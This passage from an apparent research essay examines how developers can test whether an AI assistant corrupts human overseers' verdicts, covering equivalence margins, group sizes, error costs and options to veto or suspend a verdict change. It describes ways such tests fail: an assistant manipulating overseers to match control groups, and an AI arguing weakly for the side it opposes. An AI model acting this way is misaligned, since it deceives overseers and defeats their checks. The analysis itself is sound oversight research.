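Groups of 40 are too small for this margin. Even if both groups finished at exactly 70%, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −20 to 20 points. About 176 people per group would narrow it to plus or minus 10 points. That would be enough to show that a 15-point gap isn't due to chance, but not that it exceeds the margin.

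The developer needs more people if overseers discuss their verdicts. If they deliberate at tables of five and any two verdicts from the same table correlate at 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, by the earlier formula for correlated verdicts. The developer then needs about 390 people per group, or 78 tables, to match the precision of 176 people who answer privately.

A developer who wants a good chance of demonstrating agreement needs even more people. If approval is really 70% in both groups, about 550 people per group would give a 90% chance of passing. Lakens warns against planning for a true difference of zero when there is reason to expect a small one. If the assistant raises approval from 67% to 70%, the developer needs about 925 people per group for the same 90% chance, even though a 3-point effect is well within the margin.

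The last row of the table is possible because a difference can be real and still be too small to matter. In one of Lakens's examples, researchers want to know whether carrying heavy boxes affects people's mood, and decide to ignore differences below half a point on their scale. A difference of 0.32 points is inconclusive with 15 people in each condition, but with 200 it is both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than half a point.

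### Careless studies look like agreement

In most experiments, carelessness makes it harder for researchers to find what they are looking for, but when they are looking for agreement, carelessness can make it easier to find. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is bad at detecting differences will make two treatments seem more alike than they are.

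Secret AI use would shrink the measured gap in a study of overseers. In the earlier example, a true gap of 32 points shrank to about 6 when 80% of the unexposed group also consulted an AI. With enough participants, the assistant would pass a test with a 10-point margin despite having changed the verdicts of a third of its users. Overseers who click through the cases without reading them would also shrink the gap, because the assistant's writing could not affect them.

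The agency considers it scientifically ideal for a trial to have three groups, with one getting the new treatment, one an established treatment and one a placebo. If the established treatment doesn't beat the placebo, something is wrong with the trial. Researchers studying overseers could similarly add a group whose AI has hidden instructions to push for approval. If the study can't detect that push, finding no effect from the ordinary assistant is very weak evidence that it has none.

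The agency also says that passing the margin does not guarantee a drug a favorable decision, because regulators must still consider the rest of the evidence. A developer should likewise consider other evidence about an assistant that passes, especially since two groups can have matching percentages for quite different reasons.

### Where the margin comes from

A 15-point gap fails an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but, if the groups are large enough, passes one with a margin of 20. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the gap can choose the result. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that setting the margin beforehand is also difficult. A very small margin leaves the study with little chance of showing agreement, and a very large one makes a finding of agreement meaningless.

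One natural standard is the amount by which unexposed groups differ from one another, which developers would have to measure on their own cases. Suppose twenty unexposed groups of 40 people judge the hospital record, and their approval rates average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Part of that spread is sampling noise. Groups of 40 people who answer privately would have a standard deviation of about 7.9 points even if nothing but chance distinguished them. Removing the noise leaves

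*spread between groups = √(10² − 7.9²) ≈ 6.1 points.*

Two groups with this spread would differ by less than about 17 points 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × 6.1), so the developer could set the margin at 17. If the developer didn't subtract sampling noise, the margin would be 28. The confidence interval already allows for that noise, so leaving it in the margin would count it twice and give the smallest studies the widest margins.

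Even twenty groups of 40 people give only a rough estimate of the right margin. If the groups' results follow a bell curve, the margin could be anywhere from 0 to about 34 points. With 200 people per group and the same underlying spread, the range would be about 11 to 27. Developers who can't afford 4,000 participants for one case could pool the estimates from many similar cases.

Drug regulators already scale margins in this way. A generic drug has to behave in the body much like the original, but some drugs give very different readings even when the same person takes them twice. Davit, Chen and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration widens the acceptance limits for these drugs in proportion to the original's variability, which avoids unnecessarily large trials. *The bioequivalence of highly variable drugs and drug products* notes that scaled limits are less sensitive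 to real differences between the two drugs' averages. It mentions a proposal to also require their average ratio to stay between 0.8 and 1.25, however variable the original is.

The test for overseers needs a similar cap. People are probably easiest to steer on cases where their verdicts are unstable, which is also where a scaled margin would be widest. A developer could cap the margin at, say, 15 points and label cases that need a wider one as unstable instead of passing them.

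Researchers who want to replace human raters with AI must also decide how much divergence to tolerate, because human raters disagree with one another. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human rating in each panel with an AI's and check how much agreement falls. By default, they let disagreement rise by at most 10%, so on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a human panel's score may fall from 0.6 to 0.56, or from 0.9 to 0.89. The AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

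Omar and colleagues test only whether agreement gets worse, because a two-sided equivalence test would reject an AI that improved it. A one-sided test could also avoid rejecting an assistant that teaches overseers something, but only on a scale where one direction is better, as is usually the case with agreement between raters. Higher approval of the hospital system is not better or worse in itself, so a developer comparing approval rates has to check for changes in both directions. A one-sided test would suit questions with known answers, such as whether overseers remember the hospital's rules correctly.

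Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the AI or that rater agrees better with the others. Developers could treat unexposed groups the same way, measuring how far each group is from the average of the rest. With twenty unexposed groups, the exposed group would be further out than all of them only about one time in 21 if exposure made no difference. This comparison can reveal a difference without anyone choosing a margin, but it can't establish that the groups agree.

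Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would drop the fixed margin. They argue that researchers can rarely justify one and should instead report the smallest bound that the data support. With 40 people per group, researchers would report with 95% confidence that the true gap is below about 33 points. With 1,000 per group, the bound would be about 19 points. Each developer could then decide whether such a gap is acceptable for their intended use. The proposal revives an idea from the 1970s that lost out to fixed margins, which drug regulators still require. In the basic version, researchers must choose the confidence level before seeing the data, but Koobs and Koning also derive a version that lets them choose it later.

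Publishing the bound seems sensible even when the margin is fixed, because readers can then see how close the result was. But a developer deciding whether to train on its own assistant's results has an interest in finding the gap acceptable, which is a good reason to commit to a margin first.

A margin for single cases can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose an assistant raises approval by 8 points on each of 100 cases, so that every case falls within a 10-point margin. If the cases are independent, chance differences between unexposed groups will mostly cancel out, and their average gap over 100 cases should be less than 2 points. The developer therefore needs a second, much smaller margin for the average.

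### What each mistake costs

When a gap is too large to tolerate, the developer still has to decide what to do with the new verdicts. Accepting them is a mistake if the AI corrupted the overseers' judgment, and rejecting them is a mistake if the overseers learned something. Let *C* be the cost of adopting a corrupted verdict and *I* the cost of losing a real insight. Accepting has the lower expected cost if

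*probability of learning > C / (C + I).*

In the earlier calculation, if half of all real insights are beyond unexposed people's reach, a change they fail to reproduce has a 43% probability of being learning. Suppose accepting a corrupted verdict is three times as bad as losing a real insight. The developer should then accept the change only if that probability is above 75%, so it should not accept this one. If losing the insight is instead twice as bad as accepting a corrupted verdict, the threshold is 33% and the developer should accept the change.

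The same formula shows when the test is worth running. In that calculation, a successful reproduction raised the probability of learning only to 67%, so a developer with a threshold of 75% would reject the new verdict whatever the unexposed group did. A developer with a threshold of 33% would accept it either way. The result can change the decision only if a corrupted verdict is between 0.75 and 2 times as bad as a lost insight. This range is much wider, from 0.25 to 4 times, in cases where people can find the good reasons by themselves, because the probability of learning was 20% after a failed reproduction and 80% after a successful one.

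These harms depend on how the developer will use the verdict. An AI trained on a corrupted verdict about the hospital could withhold prognoses from thousands of patients, some of whom will die before anyone notices the error. An insight that a developer rejects this year may come up again next year, so rejecting it usually does less harm, unless the delay prolongs a serious wrong.

### Veto, suspend or accept for now

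When unexposed people don't reproduce a verdict change, a developer can veto the change and keep training on the old verdict, suspend the case from training while someone investigates, or accept the new verdict provisionally, with a plan for reversing it.

Suppose an investigation costs 0.1 and reaches the right answer 90% of the time. With a 43% chance of learning, the expected costs are as follows.

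| Response | Corrupted verdict costs 3, lost insight costs 1 | Corrupted verdict costs 1, lost insight costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Veto | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Suspend and investigate | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Suspending has the lowest expected loss in both columns, but only because the investigation is assumed to be right 90% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, suspending would have an expected loss of 0.53 in the first column, and a veto would be better. The investigators could check the AI's facts, give its reasons to a transfer group or add the strongest reasons on the other side. The 90% figure is probably optimistic when the disagreement is about how much weight a consideration deserves.

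If the developer leaves this case out of training, the hospital's AI will still meet families who ask it to keep quiet, and it will do whatever it has learned from other cases. If a wrong answer would be dangerous, the developer can have the AI refer these requests to a doctor during the investigation.

Provisional acceptance makes most sense when the stakes are low and the developer can undo the training. Undoing it requires recording which verdicts came from AI-assisted overseers and keeping a version of the model that wasn't trained on them. Reversal gets harder with time, because once millions of people use a model trained on the new verdict, some will adopt that verdict, and researchers will struggle to find an unexposed group for a second test.

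In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues favor investigating large divergences one at a time. They point out that an AI might move people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll and still influence them for the better, for example by giving them information the poll lacked. It would be wrong to penalize the model for that. They are most concerned about divergences that materially benefit the model's developer. If the company behind the hospital's AI also supplied the overseers' assistant, a 40-point rise in approval would deserve a particularly close look.

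Some large divergences will be due to chance. A developer that compares 65 proposals, as Hewitt and colleagues did, and flags every result with a p-value below 0.05 should expect about three false alarms even if the AI has no effect. Repeating the comparison with new people would remove most of these false alarms.

### When the comparison becomes a filter

Vetoing every unexpected change of mind would be open to the objection Dai raised against a filter he had considered, one that would flag opinions a person would not naturally hold. If Dai changed his mind for good reasons in a direction the filter's model did not predict, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI suspicious, and he might keep the idea to himself. Moral progress would then depend less on what people thought than on what the filters' builders had predicted.

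Dai also worried that such a failure could be permanent. People would have to work together to improve the filters, but nobody could tell whether a colleague who proposed a change was fixing the model or attacking it. Christiano replied that he would rather look at a message's effects than model its sender. He accepted that when people try to answer moral questions together, his proposal would look much like the filter Dai described.

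An unexposed group is less vulnerable to this objection than a predictive model, because its members are real people who can surprise the researchers. If moral opinion changes, a new group will show the change. The objection applies more strongly if developers keep using old results or replace the people with a simulation. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen each new model with simulated users, and to run an experiment with human participants only when the simulation gives an unusual result. That would save a great deal of money, but the simulation could miss a harmful influence that its designers had not anticipated, and then no human experiment would follow.

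Overseers may also censor themselves. If they know the developer discards any change of mind that unexposed people don't share, they have little reason to report one or to explain it carefully. They have more reason to do both if the developer instead suspends the verdict and asks for their reasons.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealized deliberation has a single correct version. One response he considers is to tolerate the vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Likewise, a developer can be fairly confident in rejecting a verdict that no unexposed group comes close to reaching, even if it can't tell which of the groups' verdicts is best.

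Carlsmith goes further and suggests treating idealized selves as advisers, whose conclusions a person may still reject even if they all agree. On this view, unexposed verdicts are advice, and someone has to take responsibility for accepting or overruling them. This approach is easier to defend when people are choosing values for themselves. But a developer who overrules unexposed overseers is also choosing how an AI will treat patients, who had no part in the decision.

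### Why matching should not be the goal

Even if agreement with unexposed people is a good sign, an assistant rewarded for producing it would do best by leading people to the conclusions they would have reached unaided. Mentioning a fact that unexposed overseers usually miss would widen the gap between the exposed and unexposed groups and lower the assistant's reward. Kroner Dale and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged, which might lead a model to stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

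An assistant could also earn this reward without staying silent. Suppose it predicts that an unexposed group would finish at 55%, and an overseer has just thought of an excellent objection that few others would find. The assistant could narrow the expected gap by talking the overseer out of the objection. Training for agreement with unexposed people could therefore teach an AI to manipulate anyone who notices something they would miss.

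Kroner Dale and colleagues say that their benchmark is not a target for training, and that a perfect correlation with deliberative polls is not necessarily the best result. But they treat a correlation near zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, so the comparison can still serve as a warning.

Developers can turn the test into a target without meaning to. If they build twenty versions of an assistant and release the one with the smallest gap between the verdicts people reach with and without it, they have selected for agreement between those verdicts, even though they didn't reward any version for it. The released version's score will also be partly luck. Testing it again on new cases would correct for the luck, but it might still be the version that tells people least.

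### Asking the AI to argue the other side

When the exposed group's verdicts differ greatly from the unexposed group's, researchers can check whether the AI could have led people just as easily to the opposite verdict. Carlsmith, who credits a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked regardless of its content. An audience has little reason to trust what an orator has convinced them of if he could have convinced them of anything.

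To apply this, researchers could recruit new overseers and randomly assign them an AI that argues for approval or one that argues against it. A case on which opinion is fairly evenly split works best, because approval can then move in either direction. Suppose 50% of unexposed people end up approving. If the AI can raise approval to 75% or lower it to 27%, its skill explains the movement better than the merits of either side. If it can raise approval to 75% but lower it only to 46%, the merits of the arguments for approval seem to explain some of the movement.

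In the Hong Kong experiment, chatbots moved moral judgments in both directions, so a developer should expect many assistants to do badly on this check. A bad result wouldn't prove manipulation, because a balanced question has good arguments on both sides, and an honest advocate for either side might persuade people who had heard only that side. An uneven result can also mislead, because people are more easily persuaded by arguments that suit their existing prejudices.

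Carlsmith sees limits to the principle itself. People grow attached to their home town, and would have grown just as attached to another, but we don't usually think of this as brainwashing. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. The novel might pass the check, because its effect depends on what it says, but an altruist could still regard it as brainwashing. The usual reason to distrust an orator who can argue anything is that his success doesn't depend on whether his claims are true, but that reason is less useful to someone who doubts that there are independent truths about value.

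An AI could also cheat by arguing badly for the side it opposes. To get overseers to approve the hospital system, it could make a strong case for approval and a weak one against it, which would make approval look well supported. Researchers could ask another company's AI to argue the other side, but then a difference in skill between the two AIs could look like a difference in the strength of the arguments.
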